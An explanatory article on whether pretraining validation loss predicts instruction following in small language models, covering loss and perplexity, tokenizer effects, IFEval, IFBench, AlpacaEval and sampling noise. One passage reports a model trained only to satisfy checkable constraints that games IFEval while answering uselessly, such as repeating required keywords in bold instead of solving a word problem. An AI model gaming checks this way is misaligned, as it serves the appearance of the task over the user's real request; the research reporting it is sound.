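# Does pretraining validation loss predict how well small language models follow instructions?

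## Validation loss, instruction following and what would make one a proxy for the other

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on a very large body of ordinary writing and code, which they call pretraining, and then tune it to do what people ask. Throughout pretraining they track the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text they kept out of its training data. Validation loss takes little compute to measure and is available before the model is tuned, so developers also use it to choose between sets of training data, or between copies of a model from different weeks of one run. They usually want a model that follows instructions, so choosing this way is sound only if the model with the lower loss tends to become the better assistant. That assumption is least secure for small language models, those with up to about 4 billion parameters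 (the adjustable weights inside the model).

### What the loss measures

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The validation loss, or cross-entropy, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

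N is the number of tokens and $x_i$ is the true token at position i. The logarithm is natural, so the loss is measured in nats. A lower loss is better. If the held-out text contains the four tokens "The cat sat down" and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 0.22, and their average is 1.15 nats per token. The loss depends only on the probability given to the true token. If the true token is "sofa" and its probability is the same in both cases, the loss is the same whether the model puts most of the remaining probability on "couch" or on "umbrella". The average also gives every token equal weight, so a comma counts as much as a date.

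Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. In the example it is $e^{1.15}$, or about 3.2, as if the model were choosing evenly among about three tokens. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, explains that a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1 and a model that guesses uniformly has a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary. In *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026), a standard model with 238 million parameters had a perplexity of 14.65 after 12.5 billion training tokens and 12.15 after 100 billion. These equal losses of 2.68 and 2.50, so eight times the data lowered the loss by less than 0.2 nats.

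Bits per byte spreads the same total loss over the bytes of the text instead of the tokens:

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{N}{B}\cdot\frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

B is the length of the text in bytes. "The cat sat down" is 16 bytes long, counting spaces, so the example comes to (4/16) × (1.15/0.693), or about 0.42 bits per byte.

### When two losses are comparable

Both models must be scored on the same held-out text, because a page of legal boilerplate is much easier to predict than a page of Reddit. *Byte Language Models* (2026) scores every model on the held-out set used during the training of Olmo 3, an openly documented model family: 18,523 documents from web pages, books, Wikipedia, scientific papers, code and other sources. An evaluator can easily break this condition by accident by taking a fixed number of tokens from each document collection, since models with different tokenisers are then scored on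 different stretches of text. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) acknowledges that its main evaluation has this problem, and avoids it in a separate evaluation that uses the same text for every model.

The models should also share a tokeniser. Longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions, so loss per token is not a fair comparison across tokenisers. Bits per byte is the usual correction, but it still depends somewhat on the tokeniser, although many researchers describe it as independent. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) applied it to models that have learned nothing and spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the score was best at a vocabulary of about 24,000, and two tokenisers of 200,000 entries each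 differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any training. Schaeffer and Koyejo also compared 85 trained models of 1 to 1.6 billion parameters that differed mainly in their tokenisers. They found only weak correlations between bits per byte and scores on grammar, mathematics and coding tests, the strongest being −0.30. These tests did not measure instruction following, but the results are reason enough to distrust small differences in bits per byte between models with different tokenisers.

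Context length affects validation loss because prediction gets easier with more preceding text. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 4,500-token document and a model with a 2,048-token context window. The evaluator cuts the document into three chunks, and at the start of each one the model has almost no preceding text to predict from. A model with a longer window needs fewer chunks, which lowers its loss on the same document. Overlapping the chunks shrinks this advantage but requires more computation.

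Even when loss is measured fairly, a gap between two designs for very small models may only show that one got better training settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, drew training settings at random. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of them came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

### Which stage the loss describes

Pretraining produces the base model, which continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Many developers next add mid-training, a shorter period of training on selected high-quality data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example requests paired with good responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same request and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the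 model writes its own responses, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward often comes from a program that checks the answer.

Small models go through these stages too. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) follows OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, through mid-training, SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning, first on a mix of mathematics and constrained instructions and then on mathematics alone. The model card for Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, a 3-billion-parameter model, lists pretraining on 11.2 trillion tokens, mid-training on 140 billion tokens of reasoning text, SFT and a form of preference training.

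The validation loss describes the base model, and users meet whatever comes out of the last stage. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the finished model as a nest of procedures,

$$M_{\text{post}}[M_{\text{mid}}[M_{\text{pre}}[M_{\text{rand}}]]]$$

where $M_{\text{rand}}$ is a model with random weights and the other symbols are the successive kinds of training. The builder's aim is to pick the three procedures together so that the final model does best at its tasks. Choosing $M_{\text{pre}}$ by its own loss is a shortcut that ignores how the later stages will respond to it.

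Developers can also train several models from one base model. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes three lines made from OLMo 3 7B, which is above the small range: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation and one trained by reinforcement learning without any SFT. All three have the same pretraining loss, so it cannot explain any difference in their behaviour.

Measuring the loss again after tuning does not help either. *EvoLM* (2025) did so for a range of post-trained models and found correlations near zero between perplexity and accuracy on reasoning tasks. This is not very surprising, since tuning is meant to move a model away from ordinary text. The loss is also computed with the true text before each predicted token, whereas a model answering a user continues from its own words, and small mistakes can compound, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out.

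### Following an instruction and being able to do the task

Instruction following means doing what a request asks, including its constraints and evident intent. A model can fail at it even when it can do the underlying task. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a phone game that needs a small on-device model to write short hints about known words. The hints must be in JSON, a labelled text format that the app can read. The model may write a good hint but wrap the JSON in formatting marks or translate the labels into the player's language, so the app can't use the answer. It may also return correctly formatted JSON with a wrong hint inside, which is a failure at the task.

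Tests tend to measure correctness and format together. When a script extracts the answer from a model's free text, it can mark a correct answer wrong because the format is unexpected. Biderman and colleagues warn that readers cannot separate format from correctness unless evaluators publish the script and the outputs. Evaluators of base models often avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to a few listed answers, which does not require the model to follow an instruction. Much of the evidence relating loss to "performance" uses such scores. Among tests designed for instruction following, IFEval uses a program to check stated constraints, and AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare open-ended responses.

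### Three decisions that a proxy might serve

Developers use validation loss to rank models of different sizes, to rank models of the same size, and to pick a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from a single run. It could work well for any of these uses and poorly for the others.

Validation loss differs widely between models of different sizes, and across such models it seems to track benchmark results well. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plotted benchmark results against validation bits per byte for models of several sizes, trained with several ways of stretching limited data, and the results fell onto a single curve. The results were accuracies and the probabilities of reference answers, and none of them measured instruction following.

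The relationship is less consistent among models of the same size. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that share a family, a size and an amount of data and differ only in weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training. Models with lower loss tended to perform tasks better after fine-tuning, but in three of the five groups, some models did worse than others with higher loss.

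Checkpoints are often selected without much discussion. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) evaluates each model at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss in the last phase of training. This convention is reasonable for a study of loss, but a builder who follows it before running SFT assumes that the checkpoint that best predicts text is also the best starting point for tuning.

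### Scoring the proxy

Take five finished models with invented figures, where the score is for instruction following and higher is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Rank by loss | Score after tuning | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.40 | 1 | 52 | 3 |
| B | 2.44 | 2 | 58 | 1 |
| C | 2.49 | 3 | 55 | 2 |
| D | 2.55 | 4 | 47 | 4 |
| E | 2.62 | 5 | 41 | 5 |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model with the lower loss also has the better score. Five models form ten pairs. The loss gets A against B and A against C wrong and the other eight right, so its pairwise accuracy is 80%. Guessing would give 50%. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure on the 1,225 pairs formed by 50 one-billion-parameter models, with fine-tuned task scores as the outcome. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen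 and colleagues, 2025) calls it decision accuracy and applies it to choices between pretraining datasets.

Rank correlation, in Spearman's version, uses the difference d between each model's two ranks. With n models and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The differences in the table are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 6, so ρ is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. It would be 1 if the two orders were identical and −1 if one were the reverse of the other.

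Both numbers are fairly high, but a builder who picks the model with the lowest loss gets model A and gives up six points. An average over pairs of models can be good even when the lowest-loss model is a poor choice. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) shows that with fifteen or more candidates, a Pearson correlation of 0.9 does not by itself rule out the largest possible shortfall from picking the top-scored candidate on each task. This result describes the worst case and does not predict the typical shortfall.

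Dropping D and E narrows the span of the losses from 0.22 nats to 0.09. Pairwise accuracy falls to one in three and ρ to −0.5, though A, B and C have not changed. With only three models, chance could produce almost any result, but the effect is general and is called restriction of range. It is an old problem in personnel testing. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* explains that only the people who got the job have performance ratings to correlate with their test results.

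Suppose that scores fall in a straight line as the loss rises, by b points per nat, with random variation of standard deviation $\sigma_\varepsilon$ on top. If the losses have standard deviation $\sigma_L$, the strength of the correlation is

$$|r| = \frac{b\,\sigma_L}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_L^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}}$$

*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* reports that 0.05 nats corresponded to one or two points of mean accuracy at 150 million parameters, which makes the slope b about 30. Magnusson and colleagues found that scores of one-billion-parameter runs differing only in their random seed could vary with a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tasks. If the slope is fixed at 30 and the noise at 2, losses with a spread of 0.2 nats give a correlation of 0.95, and losses with a spread of 0.02 nats give 0.29. If everything follows a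 normal distribution, pairwise accuracy drops from 90% to 59%.

A weak correlation among similar models can therefore have two explanations. Noise may be hiding a real relation, in which case more seeds and more models would reveal it. Or there may never have been a relation among models of the same size, and the apparent relation came only from pooling large and small models. Schaeffer and Koyejo document this effect of pooling with two versions of the loss itself, which correlated at 0.989 over models of many sizes but at 0.057 after they subtracted each size's average. Noise pushes pairwise accuracy towards 50%, so a result well below 50% over many models needs some other explanation.

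### Why small models are the hard case

When the choice between models is close, a builder with a large budget can often train a bigger one instead. Phones rule this out because their memory and speed limit model size. Four billion parameters take 8 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 2 gigabytes at 4 bits, and the current phones listed in *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) have 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory for everything they run. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), flagship phones in 2026 handle models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters at 4 bits. In tests on an 8-gigabyte phone, *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) found that text generation speed was roughly inversely proportional to model size.

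Once they have fixed a model's size, builders add data, usually measured in training tokens per parameter. About 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training computation, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) recovered this figure under three different ways of counting parameters. Training beyond that ratio, called overtraining, takes more computation than training a larger model to the same loss, but the smaller model takes less computation to run. Small models are trained far beyond it. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) checked 257 base models and found a median of about 6,800 tokens per parameter for dense models (those that use all their weights on every token) below 1 billion parameters, and 1,040 for those between 1 and 10 billion. SmolLM3 was trained on about 3,700 tokens per parameter.

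The remaining choices are which data to use, which optimiser settings, and which checkpoint to tune, and these often move the loss by hundredths of a nat. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* gives an example with eight 150-million-parameter models, where the lowest loss was 3.792 and the third lowest was 3.870. All seven models trained with augmented data beat the baseline in mean accuracy without any fine-tuning, so the loss was informative in the aggregate, but ranking the models by loss did not give the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

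## How instruction following is measured, and how small models score

To check whether pretraining validation loss predicts instruction following, researchers need to compare it with the tuned model's score on an instruction-following test. Several such tests exist, and a model can do very well on one and fail another almost completely.

### IFEval

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built IFEval from 541 prompts, each with one or more instructions that a program can check. The 25 types of instruction include word counts, required keywords, JSON output and a ban on commas. The researchers attached instructions at random to ordinary requests, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and edited the results by hand.

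In one prompt, the user asks who built the first artificial ice rink, wants the answer under the keys Name, Location and Year, and adds "Use less than 487 words". The sample response gives John Gamgee, London and 1876. The scoring program records a pass because the response has fewer than 487 words. It doesn't check the three keys or whether the facts are correct, so "I don't know" would also pass. The test is deliberately narrow so that it is easy to run, repeatable and independent of anyone's opinion about quality.

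The strict check runs on the response exactly as the model wrote it, which fails some responses that a person would accept. Suppose the instruction forbids commas and the model writes "Sure, here it is:" above a comma-free answer. The loose check tries again after removing the first line, the last line or the asterisks that mark bold and italic text, in every combination. Three possible edits make eight versions of the response, counting the untouched one, and it is enough for one of them to pass:

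$$\text{loose}(r,i)=\max_{t=1,\dots,8}\ \text{strict}(T_t(r),\,i)$$

Here r is the response, i is the instruction, $T_t$ is one combination of edits, and strict equals 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The loose check also passes some real failures, such as a response that meets its word limit only after its first line is removed.

Evaluators then count either prompts or instructions. If a response satisfies two of a prompt's three instructions, it counts as a failure at the prompt level and as two successes out of three at the instruction level. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, PaLM 2 Small, a Google model, scored 43% on the strict prompt-level measure and 59% on the loose instruction-level measure. Other papers, including *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), report the average of all four scores (strict and loose at each level). An "IFEval score" given without further detail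 could be any of these, which makes it hard to compare models that differ by a few points.

### IFBench and overfitting

IFEval has only 25 types of constraint, so developers can write training data for every one of them. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, noted that many leading models already scored above 80% on IFEval, some with as few as 2 billion parameters, and concluded that most had overfitted to its constraints. Their test, IFBench, has 58 new types in 300 prompts, attached to previously unreleased user requests. One constraint requires the response to contain two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both strong models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench.

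The same researchers showed that a model can follow constraints well without being helpful. They took the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model above the small range, and trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for satisfying constraints. It reached 87.8% on IFEval and about 54% on IFBench, but 1.1% on AlpacaEval, which scores the overall quality of a response. For an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through ordinary tuning, this training raised the IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2% and lowered the AlpacaEval score from 33.5% to 21.3%. One over-trained model responded to a word problem about the price of flowers by repeating the required keywords in bold.

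Pretraining validation loss could therefore predict IFEval scores without predicting helpfulness. A study could also find no link between loss and IFEval scores only because some developers trained their models for the test.

### AlpacaEval and its length bias

AlpacaEval covers open-ended requests, where no simple program could check the responses. It has 805 instructions, chosen to represent what people typed into an early chatbot demonstration. The evaluated model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each respond to every instruction. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, and gives the probability that the evaluated model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model as good as the baseline gets 50%.

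The judge favours long responses. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ran the baseline model against itself with different prompts. Its win rate was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. To correct for this, they fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference between model m and baseline b on instruction x:

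$$q = \text{logistic}\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b \;+\; \phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{\Delta\text{len}}{\text{std}(\Delta\text{len})} \;+\; (\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\Big)$$

The θ terms represent each model's general quality, Δlen is the difference in length between the two responses, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's response if both responses were equally long. With this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human users' votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models.

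The correction for length is incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised the length-controlled win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 23% to 29% only by changing the requested length. The choice of judge also matters. In a comparison by Dubois and colleagues, an older GPT-4 won 30.2% of the time with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus and 34.3% with Mistral Large. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order, but those models were far apart in quality, unlike the candidates a builder usually chooses between.

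### Instructions that conflict with the usual task

A low score on these tests may mean that the model ignored the instruction or that it lacked the skill to carry it out. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tried to separate the two. They tested tuned Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on ordinary questions, first with a normal instruction and then with a conflicting one. The conflicting instructions were to pick a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, give the opposite sentiment in sentiment classification, and return twice the answer in arithmetic. They used three datasets for each task and three wordings of each instruction, and switched off the models' thinking mode (written reasoning before the answer).

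Their main measure is the Instruction-Following Failure Rate, or IFFR. Let y be the true answer, $\hat{y}^{s}$ the model's answer under the normal instruction and $\hat{y}^{ns}$ its answer under the conflicting one:

$$\text{IFFR} = P(\hat{y}^{ns}=y \mid \hat{y}^{s}=y)$$

If a model gets 80 questions out of 100 right and still gives the true answer to 60 of those 80 when told to answer wrongly, its IFFR is 75%. The 20 questions it originally got wrong do not count.

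| Size | RACE-Middle (reading) | ARC-Challenge (science) | Rotten Tomatoes (sentiment) | MAWPS (arithmetic) | MultiArith (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 95.72 | 79.75 | 93.57 | 60.83 | 60.69 |
| 2B | 97.97 | 92.06 | 84.14 | 24.21 | 21.51 |
| 4B | 80.74 | 36.06 | 36.83 | 25.23 | 19.91 |
| 9B | 25.09 | 20.06 | 49.92 | 4.19 | 5.19 |
| 27B | 4.15 | 0.53 | 8.63 | 5.61 | 17.73 |

On RACE-Middle, the failure rate fell from 95.72% to 4.15% as the models grew, with most of the drop above 4 billion parameters. The 0.8B model answered 70% of these questions correctly under the normal instruction but almost never responded to the change of instruction. Between 0.8B and 2B, both accuracy and the failure rate rose on all three multiple-choice datasets. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy rose from 65% to 80% and the failure rate from 80% to 92%. The 0.8B model's failure rate on ARC-Challenge had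 a standard deviation of 14 points across the three wordings, so the increase could be due to the phrasing.

Among the larger models, the main exception to the downward trend is MultiArith, where the failure rate rose from 5.19% at 9B to 17.73% at 27B, although accuracy improved from 78% to 97%. The standard deviation across wordings at 27B was 8.77 points, so this too is weak evidence of a real reversal. Wording mattered even more in sentiment classification. On a set of financial sentences, the 9B model had a mean failure rate of 57% with a standard deviation of 47 points, so it must have mostly followed the instruction under one wording and mostly failed to under another.

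The arithmetic results for small models are weak evidence. The 0.8B and 2B models solved only about 16 and 11 of the 180 MultiArith problems under the normal instruction, so their failure rates rest on few cases. The IFFR is also lenient, because it counts a failure only when the model returns the original answer. If the answer is 12 and a model asked to double it responds with 31, the IFFR records no failure. Bad arithmetic may therefore explain part of the 2B model's low failure rate.

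Larger models in a family usually have lower pretraining loss, so the overall trend is consistent with loss predicting instruction following. But Farajidizaji and Raina tested only one family and reported no pretraining losses. They also tested only finished models, so their results cannot separate a larger model's gains in pretraining from its gains in tuning. The results also don't address choices between models of the same size.

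### Scores of released small models

Qwen publishes scores for its small models in their model cards. The last row below comes from the card for the 4B model, which uses thinking mode by default. All figures are percentages.

| Model | IFEval, no thinking | IFEval, thinking | IFBench, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.1 | 44.0 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.2 | 72.5 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 61.2 | 78.6 | 41.3 |
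| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 83.4 | 87.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | – | 89.8 | 59.2 |

Qwen3.5-2B scored six points higher than the older Qwen3-1.7B at following checkable instructions with thinking enabled, but seven points lower without it. Pretraining loss ranks the two base models in a single order, so it can't predict both results. Qwen3.5-2B did worse without thinking even though, in the same mode, it scored 55.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 40.2% for Qwen3-1.7B.

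IFEval scores are also nearing the maximum. The two 4B models are 2.4 points apart on IFEval and 8.8 points apart on IFBench, where Qwen3.5-4B now scores well above GPT-4.1's 2025 result.

Other models of the same size do much worse. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports an average of 31.3% over the four IFEval figures for a tuned 4-billion-parameter model. That is almost 60 points below Qwen3.5-4B, which is too large a gap for the difference in scoring to explain. Most of it must come from differences in the data the developers used to train the two models, before and during tuning.

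A few released models have both a loss-like figure and an instruction-following score. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measures how well base models compress text, which amounts to measuring their loss. Llama-3.2-1B scored 8.18 and Gemma 3 1B scored 8.95, where lower is better. *IndicIFEval* (2026) tested the tuned versions on 321 English prompts, and Llama scored 54.2% and Gemma 65.1%. Llama was therefore better at predicting text but about 11 points worse at following instructions. However, Meta and Google tuned these models separately, and a pretraining measure doesn't capture the effects of tuning. A fair test needs base models that go through the same tuning.

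### Base models against tuned ones

Evaluators have no standard way of putting a request to a base model, which makes it hard to tell how much of a score comes from tuning. Pyatkin and colleagues left the scores of their base models blank because those models had no chat template, the fixed layout that marks where a user's message ends and the reply begins. The distinction between base and tuned models is less clear in newer models. Qwen has already trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on the markers its chat template uses, although it does not intend the model for direct conversation.

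In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) adapted every checkpoint to the test. They tried prompts with worked examples and several kinds of fine-tuning, using up to 37,000 IFEval-style requests, and kept the best result. The best IFEval score for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 was 49.6% starting from the pretrained checkpoint and 70.5% from the post-trained one.

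Both scores come from models trained further after pretraining, so they don't show performance before and after tuning. The 49.6% is the highest score Vergara-Browne and colleagues could reach by training the pretrained model for the test, and the base model may well score lower without that training. The 70.5% benefits from Hugging Face's tuning data, which included instructions built on IFEval's rules. The 21-point difference therefore reflects both general improvement and practice on the types of constraint in the test.

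The amount of tuning data also affects IFEval scores. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* compared tuning on a full dataset with tuning on carefully selected subsets of it. The subsets gave better results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset gave better results on IFEval. Researchers who compare base models by their IFEval scores need to use the same amount of tuning data for each, or they may mistake its effect for a difference in pretraining.

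### How large a gap has to be

The weakest models score close together near the bottom of a test, so their scores barely reflect differences in ability. On IFEval, the bottom is well above zero. Vergara-Browne and colleagues adapted a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that started from random weights instead of pretrained ones, and it reached 26.6%. A model that has learned very little can still leave out commas or stay under a word limit. An IFEval score in the twenties is therefore little evidence that pretraining contributed anything.

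The five lowest systems on the AlpacaEval leaderboard in March 2024, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, had length-controlled win rates between 2.1% and 4.0%. When the judge prefers the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, almost every time, its verdicts are hardly any use for telling which of two weak models is better. A weaker baseline or easier questions would help. In *TinyHelen's First Curriculum*, Yang, Kindratenko and Zhai (2025) wrote a test of 1,594 questions with a restricted vocabulary for models of 1 and 14 million parameters, and scored the responses for grammar, coherence and relevance to the question.

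Away from the floor, the main limit is the number of prompts. If a model passes a share p of n prompts, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that passes 60% of IFEval's 541 prompts, the standard error is 2.1 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 4 points either way. The margin on the gap between two such models is about 6 points if their errors are independent. Because both models see the same prompts, comparing their results prompt by prompt can reduce that margin. If they disagree on a quarter of the prompts, it falls to about 4 points. IFBench is noisier because it has only 300 prompts. Without a prompt-by-prompt comparison, two models near 40% need to be almost 8 points apart for the gap to exceed the margin. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) describes a larger test, MulDimIF, with 1,200 program-checked samples, which would cut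 the margin on a single score to under 3 points.

In *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), the standard model scored 34.94% on strict prompt-level IFEval after pretraining on 400 billion tokens and 36.60% after a trillion. The extra data presumably lowered the loss, but the difference of nine prompts is too small to tell whether it also improved instruction following.

Tests scored by a judge model have another source of error, because the verdict can change with the choice of judge or from one run to the next. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which covers a 32-billion-parameter model, treats the difference between 0.58 and 0.59 on an instruction-following test as within judge noise. The model's developers also rescored the responses from a separate head-to-head test with three more judges. Averaging over judges reduces this error, but not the error from using a limited number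 of prompts.

Scores also vary with the random seed used in training. Magnusson and colleagues found that they varied by up to 2 points on most base-model tasks. If IFEval scores varied by 2 points, a researcher who trained two models once each, and scored them near 60% without comparing their results prompt by prompt, would need a gap of about 8 points to be confident that one recipe was better.

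These margins are large compared with the score differences that loss would have to predict. If instruction-following scores changed with loss at the rate in the earlier example, about 30 points per nat, a loss difference of 0.05 nats would correspond to a 1.5-point difference in score. Reducing the margin on an unpaired gap to 1.5 points would take about 8,200 prompts, fifteen times as many as IFEval has.

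Sampling noise is less of a problem in studies with many models, because a trend may be clear even when the difference between any two models is not. But noise still limits the correlation these studies can find. Suppose the true IFEval scores of a group of similar models have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the sampling noise has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. A proxy that predicted the true scores perfectly would then have a correlation of 0.82 with the measured scores. If the standard deviation of the true scores were 1 point, the correlation would be 0.43.

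## What next-token loss averages over: grammar, knowledge and speaker intent

Validation loss could fail to predict instruction following even if both were measured without noise. The loss is an average over every token in the held-out text, and few of those tokens depend on what somebody asked for. People often make the stronger claim that next-token loss mainly measures syntax. If that were true, a developer could keep lowering a model's loss by improving its grammar and still have an assistant that writes well but misreads requests.

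### Syntax, semantics and pragmatics

Syntax is the set of rules for arranging words into sentences. For example, English syntax requires "are" rather than "is" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." Semantics is the literal meaning of words and sentences. "The keys ate the cabinet" is syntactically correct, but keys can't eat. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is grammatical and meaningful, but recognizing that it's false takes knowledge of the world. Pragmatics is how context shapes what a speaker means.

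Understanding a request depends heavily on pragmatics. "Can you shorten this email?" is literally a question about ability, so "Yes" is a correct but useless answer. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, "Have you seen my phone?" It answered that it had, whereas most people would have said where the phone was. IFEval barely tests this skill because its constraints are explicit.

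A single token can depend on syntax, meaning and context at once. If each word belongs to one class, such as noun or verb, the loss on a word splits exactly into two parts:

$$-\ln p(\text{word}) = -\ln p(\text{class}) - \ln p(\text{word}\mid\text{class})$$

Suppose the text reads "She filled the kettle". After "the", a model gives a probability of 0.9 to the next word being a noun, and "kettle" gets 5% of that probability. Predicting a noun adds 0.11 nats to the loss, and predicting which noun adds 3.00. Grammar helps a great deal by narrowing the options to nouns, but almost all of the remaining loss comes from uncertainty about which noun comes next.

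### How an average hides a small group of tokens

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 held-out tokens depend on understanding what someone asked for. If a model's loss falls by 1 nat on each of those 20, making each correct token 2.7 times as likely, its average loss over all 1,000 falls by 0.02 nats. The average falls by the same amount if the loss instead falls by about 0.0204 nats on each of the other 980, making each correct token only 2% more likely. The average alone therefore doesn't show which improvement occurred.

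In general, the average is a weighted sum over groups of tokens,

$$L=\sum_k w_k L_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of tokens in group k and $L_k$ is the average loss within it. A group with a small share can even get worse while the total improves. If a model loses 1 nat on each of the 20 tokens and gains 0.05 on each of the 980, its average still falls by 0.029.

The figure of 20 is invented, and the arithmetic doesn't show that real models behave this way. The same weights produce every prediction, so a model that gets better at most tokens may well get better at the intent-dependent ones too.

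Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, found two models with similar average loss but different strengths. Both had a billion parameters and were trained on the same mixture of data. One was a transformer, the standard design, which can access any earlier token directly, and the other was a recurrent network, which compresses all earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory. Their average losses were roughly matched, especially late in training. But the recurrent network's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher on tokens that completed a five-token sequence already present earlier in the text, where copying is enough to predict the next token. It made up the difference with lower loss on nouns and other content words outside repeated sequences.

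Li and Merrill did not test instruction following. But many requests ask a model to reuse names, figures or sentences from the prompt, so a weakness at copying could matter a lot to a user, and a developer who compared only the overall averages would miss it. Separate averages like these use the same token losses as the overall figure, so they take almost no extra computation.

### Which tokens carry the loss

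A trained model's remaining loss seems to come mostly from content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives. If loss mainly measured syntax, much of the remaining loss should come from function words, the grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "is". *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) found that the next token in human-written text was missing from the ten tokens GPT-2 models rated most likely for 42.4% of tokens in content words and 12.0% of tokens in function words.

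These figures imply a minimum loss. A token outside the top ten can have a probability of at most 1 in 11, so its loss is at least 2.4 nats. The misses alone add at least 1.0 nat to the average loss on content words and at least 0.3 to the average on function words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found a matching difference inside models, which settle their predictions of function words and punctuation in early layers but need context brought in by later layers to predict content words.

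The difference in loss between two good models can also come mostly from content words. Li and Merrill compared a 7-billion-parameter transformer with a hybrid model that adds recurrent layers, both larger than the small models considered here. The hybrid's advantage was 0.0384 nats on content words and 0.0238 on function words. It was smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones, and almost vanished on long repeated sequences. The number of words in each class partly explains these differences. In an idealised setting, Li and Merrill prove that the avoidable loss on a class of words can't exceed the logarithm of the number of words in it. The limit is 2.3 nats for a class of 10 words and 9.9 nats for 20,000 nouns, which leaves far more room for one model to beat another on nouns.

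Common words make up so much of any text that they can outweigh rare words in the average loss. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025), models of 85 and 450 million parameters with larger vocabularies had a lower loss on the 2,500 most frequent words and a higher loss on the 20,000 rarest, but their average loss was still lower. Someone choosing among these models by average loss would have picked one that was worse at rare words, which probably include many of the names and technical terms in users' requests.

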